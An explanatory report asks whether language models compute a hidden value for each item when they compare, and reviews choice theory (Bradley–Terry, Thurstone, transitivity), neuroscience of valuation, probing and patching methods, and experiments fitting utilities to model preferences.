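# Do Language Models Give Each Item a Hidden Value When They Compare? Evidence and Tests

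## The question and the background it needs

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can say in one word whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. That word doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have worked out a length for each river and compared the two. It may also have judged the two names together without settling on a length for either, or picked the Nile because it is more famous. The same uncertainty applies to every comparison people ask these models to make, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, which of two essays is better, or which of two tasks the model would rather do. A model may not make all these comparisons in the same way.

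Rivers are a convenient place to start because the question has a right answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also points out that most pairs of entities are never directly compared on the web, so a model can seldom have memorised the answer. It has to produce the answer from what it has stored about each river, or from cues in the question.

### Four routes to a verdict

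On the value-first account, the model computes a number for each river and then compares the numbers. The Danube gets something like 2,850 km and the Nile something like 6,650 km, so the model answers that the Nile is longer. The numbers need not be in kilometres, as long as longer rivers get higher numbers. But the Danube's number must stay the same whether the model is comparing the Danube with the Nile or with the Thames. In this report, an item value is a single number of this kind, which the model computes internally for one item on the dimension being compared.

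Direct comparison does not use item values. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) likens it to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without measuring the weight of either. A network could similarly judge which of two rivers is longer from differences in what it has stored about them, such as the size of the basin and the number of countries each flows through, without ever computing a length for either river. In the crudest case, it would recall a sentence that compares the two.

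According to the surface-cue account, the model chooses based on how famous the items are, the order in which they are mentioned, or word association, such as a river's name often appearing near words like "longest". These cues often give the right answer, so relying on them is hard to distinguish from knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues note that people remember Mount Everest precisely because it is the tallest peak.

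This account partly overlaps with the value-first one. Fame is also one number per item, so a model that always picked the more famous river would produce a fully consistent ranking, but its hidden number would measure fame instead of length. Order of mention is different because it depends on how each question is worded, so it doesn't give a river a fixed value across questions.

Finally, a model may use different methods for different items. It might compare lengths for familiar rivers and rely on fame for obscure ones. Lehmann and colleagues found signs of such a mixture in larger models. If that is right, the question of whether a model computes item values has no single answer, even for one model and one kind of comparison.

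### Three numbers that go by the name of value

Suppose an analyst records a model's answers to thousands of questions comparing rivers, then fits a number to each river so that rivers with higher numbers tend to win. These numbers are as-if values. They may predict new choices very well, but they describe only the choices, not how the model makes them. If the model had always picked the more famous river, the numbers would be fame scores, even if the analyst called them something else. Economists know this point from Milton Friedman's example of a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry but need not know any (retold in Hayden and Niv, 2021, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*). Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) state in a footnote to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that they use "preferences"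 in this as-if sense and imply nothing about mechanism.

The claim that a model has item values, by contrast, is about what happens inside it, and that claim can be false even when the as-if values fit its comparisons well.

The stated value is the number the model gives when someone asks "How long is the Danube?" It comes from a separate run from the comparison, so a model could retrieve the figure when asked for it but never retrieve it when asked which of two rivers is longer. Information inside a model can also fail to reach the output at all. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports models that encode the direction of a causal relation but do not express it in their yes-or-no answers.

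A model can hold many facts about an item without holding the one number that a comparison needs. For example, when asked whether Mozart (1756–1791) or Schubert (1797–1828) lived longer, a model may have all four dates and still never compute the two lifespans, 35 years and 31. The gap between having the facts and having the number is wider with preferences. Hayden and Niv consider an apartment hunter who knows the price, area, neighbourhood and amenities of each candidate. The hunter can combine these into one score per apartment, choose on price alone, or compare the apartments on each dimension and take the one that wins most of them. All three methods start from the same facts, but only the first involves an item value.

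### The machinery

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists one after another. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), to give an idea of the scale, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. The list at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, the state $h$ at a token after layer $l$ becomes

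$$h^{l+1} = h^{l} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ is the contribution of attention and $m^l$ that of a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Attention is the part that fetches information from other tokens, by weighing how relevant each of them is and copying a transformed version of their states. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the result as parallel streams of processing, one for each token position.

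After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two scores is the log-odds of one answer over the other:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Nile})}{P(\text{Danube})} = z_{\text{Nile}} - z_{\text{Danube}}.$$

Log-odds of 2 for the Nile mean that "Nile" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Danube". The order in which the rivers are mentioned can shift the log-odds, so it helps to ask the question in both orders. The choice margin is the average of the two results. If the log-odds for the Nile are 1 when the Danube comes first and 3 when the Nile comes first, the choice margin is 2.

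Attention in these models runs only from left to right, so a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", the hidden states at "Danube" therefore cannot depend on which river comes second. They would be numerically identical if the sentence went on "or the Thames". This is not evidence for the value-first account, because left-to-right attention guarantees it under every account. If the prompt lists the rivers first and asks about length afterwards, the hidden states at "Danube" also cannot reflect that the question is about length.

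The state at "Nile" can draw on everything about the Danube, so it may contain the Nile's length, the difference between the two lengths, or a finished verdict. With the Danube held fixed, the difference rises exactly as the Nile's length does, so a number that tracks length at this position could be an item value or already part of the comparison. For written numbers, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced the comparison to the position of the second number, which corresponds to "Nile" here. Only the final token has access to the whole input, and the answer has to come from there. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, any lengths it writes down become text that later tokens can attend to.

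To look for an item value, researchers treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, so that the position of a state along it is one number. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from hidden states; the yes-or-no version in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies the state by learned weights to get one number and converts that number into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is there for the taking. It does not show that the model takes it. The composers make the difference plain. If the states encode the year of birth along one direction and the year of death along another, with weights $w_{\text{birth}}$ and $w_{\text{death}}$ that read them off, a linear probe can simply use

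$$(w_{\text{death}} - w_{\text{birth}}) \cdot h = \text{year of death} - \text{year of birth}$$

and report lifespans that the model itself never worked out.

Interventions test more directly what the model uses. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, as does the similar method in *Σ-Mem* (2026). Activation patching copies all or part of the hidden states from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. For example, if the model is asked which is longer, "the Danube or the Rhine", it should choose the Danube. A researcher can overwrite the states at "Danube" with those at "Thames" from a run on "the Thames or the Rhine". If the answer changes to the Rhine, the verdict depends on something at that position. It need not be a length, because the patch replaced everything the model had computed there about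 the Danube, including its fame.

### The same dispute about people and animals

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long debated this question about brains, and the term "value-first" comes from them. Vlaev and colleagues arrange theories of choice by how much valuation they involve. At one end, each option has a value that does not depend on the alternatives, so someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich will still prefer it when cake is also offered. Theories in the middle keep internal scales but let an option's value depend on the alternatives. Theories at the other end involve only comparison. The priority heuristic, for instance, chooses between gambles without giving any of them an overall score. It compares their smallest possible gains first, then the probabilities of those gains if the gambles are too close, and then their largest gains.

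The evidence from Vlaev and colleagues includes a study in which people chose from a menu what a 50% chance of winning £200 was worth to them. When the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60; when they were £90, £100, £110 and £120, it was £100. If people had a fixed inner price near £100, the first group would have chosen £70. Vlaev and colleagues also warn that stable choices do not refute a comparison-only theory, because a chooser who keeps meeting the same alternatives will look stable anyway, and this applies to language models too.

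Recordings from single neurons support the other side. In a 2006 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts (reviewed in Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, 2011). They used the choices to work out the relative value of the juices. For example, if a monkey chooses one unit of grape juice over three of apple half the time, a unit of grape is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple (Harvard Gazette, *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics*, 2007). In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, others the value of the chosen juice, and others which juice the monkey had chosen. These responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. In a follow-up with three juices, the response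 to juice B did not depend on whether the alternative was A or C, as we would expect if each item had its own value.

Hayden and Niv are not persuaded, citing an earlier experiment in which neurons fired weakly for a juice next to a better one and strongly for the same juice next to a worse one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute this to neurons rescaling their activity to the range of values on offer. Hayden and Niv also object that attention, vigour and planned movements all rise with value, so a neuron may track any of these. When offers come one after the other, activity during the second tends to follow the difference in value between the two. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports this finding in many neurons. A transformer's activity at the second river could likewise reflect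 either that river's value or its difference from the first, and the architecture alone is enough to raise this ambiguity, without a similar experimental finding.

Correlational evidence could not settle the matter, so researchers turned to electrical stimulation. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that weak currents raised the value of individual offers and biased monkeys' choices toward them, while strong currents made choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. These results make it hard to maintain that valuation plays no part when monkeys choose between juices. They are much weaker evidence about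 how people price gambles, and Hayden and Niv themselves allow that brains can compute values when they need to. Brains, too, may therefore use values for some choices and not for others.

### What depends on the answer

Researchers increasingly fit utilities to the choices of language models. A utility assigns each item a value so that the model's choices look as if it prefers items with higher values. Whether a utility describes anything inside the model depends on whether the model computes such values when it compares items. If it does, someone might monitor or change them. If it does not, the utility is a summary of past answers, and there is less reason to trust it when an item is compared with new alternatives or the question is reworded. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating a model's preferences as a single function risks averaging over several orderings, each coherent by itself.

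A more everyday case is the LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the two usual ways to place texts on a scale. One is to ask for a score for each text. The other is to ask which of two texts has more of the quality, then fit a scale to the verdicts. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that can use either method. The judge can give each option a whole number from 0 to 5, or it can make about 30 pairwise judgments per option. In the pairwise method, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the system keeps only the verdicts that are the same both times. The paper prefers pairs on the grounds that a judge's scoring can drift from one option to the next.

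If ratings and pairwise comparisons draw on the same item value, their results should broadly agree, apart from drift and the coarseness of a six-point scale. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found closely related directions behind yes-or-no verdicts and ratings, though for single statements and not for pairs. If the judge instead compares items directly or follows cues in the pair, its ratings need not match its verdicts, and choosing a method also means choosing what to measure. In the tests of *LILO* (2025), an optimisation method that uses a language model to estimate what a person wants, pairwise comparisons gave more reliable utilities than scores that the model stated directly. However, covering every pair among fifty texts takes 1,225 comparisons, while rating them takes only 50 judgments. Whether ratings can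 replace comparisons depends partly on how the judge reaches its verdicts.

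## What a single value per item predicts about choices

If a model computes one number for each river and compares the numbers, its verdicts must be consistent with each other in certain ways, which we can check from the verdicts alone. Economists and psychologists worked out most of these checks decades ago for people choosing between gambles or judging weights, and the checks apply to language models with a few changes.

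### From verdicts to numbers

Write $A \succsim B$ when the model judges river A to be at least as long as river B. The relation is complete if it holds in at least one direction for every pair. It is transitive if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$ together always imply $A \succsim C$. For a finite set of items, a relation has both properties exactly when there is a function $u$, giving each item a number, such that

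$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B).$$

One half of the proof holds because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. For the other half, let $u(A)$ be the number of items that A matches or beats, including itself. If $A \succsim B$, then by transitivity A matches or beats everything B does, so $u(A)$ is at least as high as $u(B)$. If A does not match or beat B, then B beats A. B's count then includes everything in A's count plus B itself, so $u(B)$ is higher.

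Counting gives the Nile 3, the Danube 2 and the Thames 1. The numbers 6,650, 2,850 and 346 would work equally well, and so would 1,000, 0 and −5. Any numbers in the same order give the same verdicts, so we can't learn from plain verdicts how much longer one river is than another.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to judgments about which of two acts is morally worse. If no function $u$ fits a model's verdicts, the model cannot have reached them by picking the act with the higher wrongness score, however sensible its explanations sound. Such a test checks only transitivity, because forcing a choice between two options makes the data complete by design, even if the chooser regards the options as tied or has no preference (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*).

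### Two formulas for uncertain choices

A language model gives each answer a probability, so the theory also has to cover win rates, the probabilities with which one item beats another. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives item $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and item $j$ a score $\theta_j$, and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j.$$

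Here $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities, but doubling every score makes the higher-scored item more likely to be chosen, so these scores carry more information than the numbers in the theorem.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927. Each time a comparison comes up, every item's value varies randomly around its mean, and the item with the higher value at that moment wins. If the variation is normal and independent between items, then

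$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the mean values, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations (how much each value varies), and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Analysts often assume the same standard deviation for every item. The win rate then depends only on the difference between the means, much as in Bradley–Terry.

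Bradley–Terry requires one fixed set of scores whose differences reproduce the log-odds for every pair. A language model may not meet this requirement, even though its log-odds for any single pair are already a difference between two output scores. The network computes both scores from a prompt that names both rivers, so the Nile's score may change when the Thames replaces the Danube.

### What the formulas rule out

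In both models, an item wins at least half the time exactly when its score or mean is at least as high as its opponent's. These values have an order, so if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. This property is called weak stochastic transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that it holds if and only if some function $u$ ranks the items the way the majority of choices does. This is the same theorem as before, with "judges at least as long" replaced by "picks at least half the time".

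Strong stochastic transitivity also uses the size of the win rates. Suppose that A's score is at least B's and B's is at least C's. If A faces C instead of B, its opponent is no stronger, so A should win at least as often. If A replaces B against C, C's opponent is no weaker, so C should lose at least as often. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. As Si (2026) sets out in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, the condition holds for any formula in which the win rate depends only on the two items' values, rising with one and falling with the other.

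Si gives an example of a failure from an experiment in which people chose between snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. They should therefore have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time.

The quadruple condition concerns differences between values. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, state it for any four items:

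$$\text{if } P(a,b) \ge P(c,d), \text{ then } P(a,c) \ge P(b,d),$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the rate at which $a$ beats $b$. It follows from arithmetic. If win rates rise with the difference in value, the premise means that $u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d)$, and moving terms across gives $u(a)-u(c) \ge u(b)-u(d)$. Take the Nile, the Danube, the Rhine and the Thames, and suppose a model picks the Nile over the Danube 70% of the time and the Rhine over the Thames 60% of the time. The gap between the Nile and the Danube is then the wider one. Adding the stretch from the Danube to the Rhine to both gaps should leave the Nile further ahead of the Rhine than the Danube is ahead of the Thames. If the model in fact picks the Nile over the Rhine 75% of the time and the Danube over the Thames 80% of the time, the condition fails, although these rates are compatible with strong transitivity. With only three items,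 Davidson and Marschak show, strong transitivity is already enough to guarantee a scale of this kind, so the quadruple condition adds something only from four items up.

Bradley–Terry makes a sharper prediction, because log-odds that are differences must add up:

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\theta_B - \theta_C) = \theta_A - \theta_C.$$

If each item has a single value, a choice margin of 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C implies a margin of 3 for A over C. These margins correspond to win rates of 88%, 73% and 95%. Conversely, if margins add up this way for every three items, an analyst can pick any reference item, use each item's margin over it as that item's score, and recover every other margin by subtraction. Additive margins are therefore equivalent to Bradley–Terry scores.

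A modest failure of additivity is only weak evidence against a single value per item, because the assumed curve may be wrong. Thurstone's formula with equal standard deviations turns the same 88% and 73% into a log-odds margin of about 3.3 for the outer pair, rather than 3. How the analyst handles order of mention also matters. If the model adds a constant bonus to the log-odds of whichever river comes first, averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels the bonus exactly, but averaging the probabilities doesn't. For instance, log-odds of 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 73% and 95%, whose average gives log-odds of about 1.7 instead of 2.

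Language models have one advantage over human subjects here. Davidson and Marschak had to assume that no choice is ever certain. Someone who always takes six cents over five and always takes a fortune over nothing has a win rate of 1 in both cases, so the formulas would absurdly make the two gaps equal. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) states more generally that differences in value play no role when every verdict is certain. With a language model, researchers who have access to the output scores can distinguish a margin of 8 from a margin of 15, even though both look like certainty in a sample of a hundred answers.

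### Counting cycles

Often an analyst has just one verdict per pair. The simplest check is then to look for circular triads, sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If item $i$ beats $s_i$ of the other items, the number of circular triads among $n$ items is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2},$$

where $\binom{n}{3}$ is the number of ways to choose three items and $\binom{s_i}{2}$ the number of ways to choose two of the items that $i$ beats. The formula works because every triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use this count to compute a measure from the 1940s, the coefficient of consistency:

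$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even.} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means no cycles and 0 means as many as possible.

Suppose a model compares the lengths of five rivers, which from longest to shortest are the Nile, the Volga, the Danube, the Rhine and the Thames. If it gets every pair right except that it puts the Thames above the Nile, the rivers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so $T = 10 - (3+3+1+0+0) = 3$. With $T_{\max} = 5$, the coefficient is 0.4. If the one mistake is the Danube above the Nile, there is a single cycle and the coefficient is 0.8. If it is the Volga above the Nile, the ranking is slightly wrong but there is no cycle, so the coefficient is 1.

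So the coefficient doesn't measure the number of mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues give a more extreme case with 102 items, where reversing one pair creates a single cycle and reversing another creates a hundred. The coefficient also depends on the number of items. If a model chooses at random for every pair, a quarter of all triads will be cycles on average, so the average coefficient is 0.5 for five items but only 0.06 for fifty. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with five items but far better than chance with fifty.

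High consistency doesn't imply stable values. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the items at random and then answers every pairwise comparison according to the shuffled order. It scores a perfect 1 for consistency on every run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated.

### One mean value per item, and still a failure

Strong transitivity is easy to misread as a test for item values in general. Suppose three items follow Thurstone's formula with means 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The win rates are

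$$P(A,B) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1.00, \qquad P(B,C) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{100.01}}\right) \approx 0.54, \qquad P(A,C) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt{100.01}}\right) \approx 0.58.$$

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C about 100% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time. Additivity fails by even more, since A's margin over B is about 28 and its margin over C is about 0.3. Yet each item has one mean value, and every pair is compared in the same way. C might be an obscure river whose length the model estimates only roughly, while its estimates for A and B are precise.

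Weak transitivity always holds under this formula, because the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time however noisy its opponent is. An intermediate condition, moderate transitivity, also holds. It requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C, unless all three rates are equal. In the example, this condition holds because 0.58 exceeds 0.54. He and Natenzon (2023) prove that moderate transitivity is the only testable consequence of a class of models that includes Thurstone's formula with unequal standard deviations. In these models, the win rate depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how hard the pair is to compare. This difficulty behaves like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing A with C cannot exceed the difficulty of comparing A with B plus that of comparing B with C.

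A single value per item guarantees strong transitivity only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues base their main test of language models on strong transitivity and state this condition explicitly. A language model that fails their test might still have a single ordering, with more noise for some items than for others. Weak transitivity is a safer test of whether one ordering exists, though it ignores how large the win rates are.

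### Several orderings at once

A chooser can violate weak transitivity even if every ranking it uses is consistent. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often, each listed from best to worst: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time, because two of the three rankings put A above B. The same is true of B over C and C over A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

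Regenwetter and colleagues show how such a cycle can arise in one person. A professor teaches in three buildings on three days of the week, and always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she is teaching. Over a term, her choices between the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop form a cycle. The pooled snack choices have a similar explanation. Si shows that a population of perfectly consistent people would produce all three rates if 58% ranked KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last, and the rest were split between three other orderings.

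Mixtures of orderings have limits of their own, though. Any ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

$$P(A,C) \ge P(A,B) + P(B,C) - 1.$$

The second professor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her choices satisfy weak transitivity and look more sensible than the first professor's, but no mixture of orderings could produce them. Any mixture that matched the first two percentages would favour A over C at least 80% of the time.

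The same limit means that the three win rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2, an average of two thirds. Direct comparison can exceed this, as it does for the apartment hunter who picks whichever apartment wins on more dimensions. If the apartments rank X, Y, Z on price, Y, Z, X on area and Z, X, Y on neighbourhood, then X always beats Y, Y always beats Z and Z always beats X, so the rates add up to 3. A cycle with win rates close to 1 would be strong evidence against a mixture, and also against one fixed value per apartment.

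| Case | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Possible as a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, margins 2 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| Snack choices | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | yes | no | yes |
| Thurstone, unequal noise | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | yes | no | yes |
| Second professor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
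| Condorcet's three orderings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | yes |
| Apartments by number of dimensions won | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no | no | no |

It isn't obvious what the mixture would consist of for a language model. The professor moves between buildings, but nothing similar happens during a forward pass, meaning one run of the network over a prompt. Wasson and colleagues note that the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, and that chance enters only when the software samples a token from them. Something else has to vary for the model to use different orderings at different times.

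The wording of a question may change which attribute the model compares. "Which river is bigger?" may bring up length in one phrasing and volume of water in another. The order in which the items are mentioned may also matter. So may sampled reasoning, because if the model writes a few sentences before answering, its words are sampled at random, and one run may compare prices and another areas. Chawla and colleagues try to exclude the effects of wording and order by repeating their test with both held fixed. However, their procedure also gives the items random labels, so two prompts in the same condition may still differ.

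If nothing varies, the mixture would have to exist inside a single pass. For example, the network could combine three stored orderings and output a probability of two thirds when two of them favor the same item. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people with incompatible values might leave several orderings in a model, which would then hold several values per item on what looks like one dimension. Thurstone's noise needs a similar reinterpretation. Nothing fluctuates in a fixed pass, so a 58% win rate for a well-known river over an obscure one would have to be a confidence level that the network computes, perhaps by shrinking the margin when it has poor information about one river.

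Pooling answers across wordings can hide cycles as well as create them. If a model cycles one way under one wording and equally strongly the opposite way under another, its average win rate is 50% for every pair. These averages satisfy weak transitivity, strong transitivity and additivity.

### What transitive choices leave open

Wasson and colleagues are right that transitivity is necessary for the kind of ranking they have in mind but not sufficient to show that a model used one, even if the model passes every test. Transitivity is especially weak evidence on factual questions, because the correct answers are themselves transitive. A model that always picks the longer river makes transitive choices, no matter how it picks.

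It doesn't even need to be right all the time. Suppose a model compares rivers directly and is correct with probability $p$ on each pair, independently of the others. Three rivers form a cycle if only the outer pair is wrong or if both adjacent pairs are wrong and the outer pair is right, so the chance of a cycle is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

At 95% accuracy, fewer than 5% of triads are circular, and the coefficient of consistency for fifty rivers is about 0.82. At 99% accuracy, the coefficient is about 0.96. A real direct comparer could easily score higher, because its mistakes would probably cluster on rivers of similar length, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle.

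Transitivity is more informative for preferences than for questions with a right answer, because a right answer can itself impose an order. It still doesn't rule out the surface-cue account, since a cue such as fame can rank items just as consistently. Additivity doesn't rule it out either. For example, if an LLM judge's log-odds of preferring one essay to another are proportional to the difference in their word counts, its margins are perfectly additive.

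Additive margins cannot rule out direct comparison either. Take a network that judges two rivers from stored facts such as the size of the basin. Write $x_{A,k}$ for fact $k$ about river A and $w_k$ for the weight that the network gives this fact. A network that takes the difference on each fact and adds up the weighted differences arrives at the margin

$$\sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}) = \sum_k w_k\,x_{A,k} - \sum_k w_k\,x_{B,k}.$$

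The right-hand side describes a different procedure, which computes a total for each river and then subtracts, while the left-hand side never computes a single number for either river. The two sides are equal for every pair of rivers, so we cannot tell from any set of choices which procedure the network follows. Telling them apart requires experiments that alter hidden states.

The argument that item values need less storage works well against a model that memorises pairs, but much less well against direct comparison in general. A thousand rivers need only a thousand values, but they form 499,500 pairs, and a model can't plausibly store a verdict for each. However, a model could compare any two rivers directly by storing five facts about each river, or 5,000 numbers in total, and applying a rule with five weights. Storing many of those facts would be useful anyway, since people ask about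 them for other purposes.

The argument is also about what a model would have to store, whereas the value-first account is about what it computes when someone asks a question. A typical question names only two rivers, so computing a value for each before comparing them saves no work. It would save work if the model had to rank fifty rivers within one prompt, because it could compute fifty values instead of making a separate comparison for every pair.

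## Experiments on the consistency of model choices

Two large experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether one value per item can account for a language model's choices. Both forced models to choose one item from each pair and presented each pair in both orders. But they compared different items and defined failure differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

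In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they gave a model each prompt ten times, with the outcomes in both orders.

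Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose which pairs to use. It started with a random selection and fitted Thurstone's formula to the answers, which gave each outcome its own mean and variance. It then favoured new pairs whose outcomes had similar means and had appeared in few comparisons.

Larger models chose more consistently. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, made more decisive choices. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted values of larger models also predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately.

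Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos, reworded questions, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. The fitted means correlated strongly across these versions, so the rankings did not depend on one particular phrasing.

The paper concludes that value systems have emerged in language models, but it measured only that larger models choose between these outcomes more nearly as if each outcome had one value. Almost everyone would make the same choice in many of the pairs, such as a kayak over an asteroid strike. A model that had learned from text which outcomes people consider better would rank them consistently, just as a model that knows geography does with rivers. The fitted values of larger models also resemble each other more, which the paper tentatively attributes to overlapping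 training data.

The models were also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, instead of choosing between two options. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time, so the ranking carries over to another kind of question. This is still evidence about choices, and for evidence from inside the models, the paper relies on a probe.

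### Fifty items and several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each set, in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

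Their test uses strong transitivity. They ranked the items in every set of three by average win rate, then measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell below the larger of two rates, the first's over the second and the second's over the third. Some shortfall arises by chance because each win rate comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, they fitted one rising curve that predicts a win rate from the gap between two items' average win rates, simulated 1,000 data sets from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed ones.

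The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. They remained larger when wording and order were held fixed, but the difference varied widely. It was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, the mixture first picks an ordering at random, giving ordering $k$ the probability $\pi_k$, and then applies that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores, except that it settles a share of the choices by coin flip. They summarise the result as an effective number of components,

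$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big).$$

Two equally common orderings give 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
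| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Eight of the 28 combinations need only one ordering. The counts close to five are the least reliable, because the mixture was limited to five orderings and, in simulations, recovered five-component mixtures less accurately. A model can have a single ordering without knowing the subject. OLMo 3 7B has one ordering for half-lives and nearly five for cities, and the paper suggests that models without the relevant knowledge default to a single uninformative ranking.

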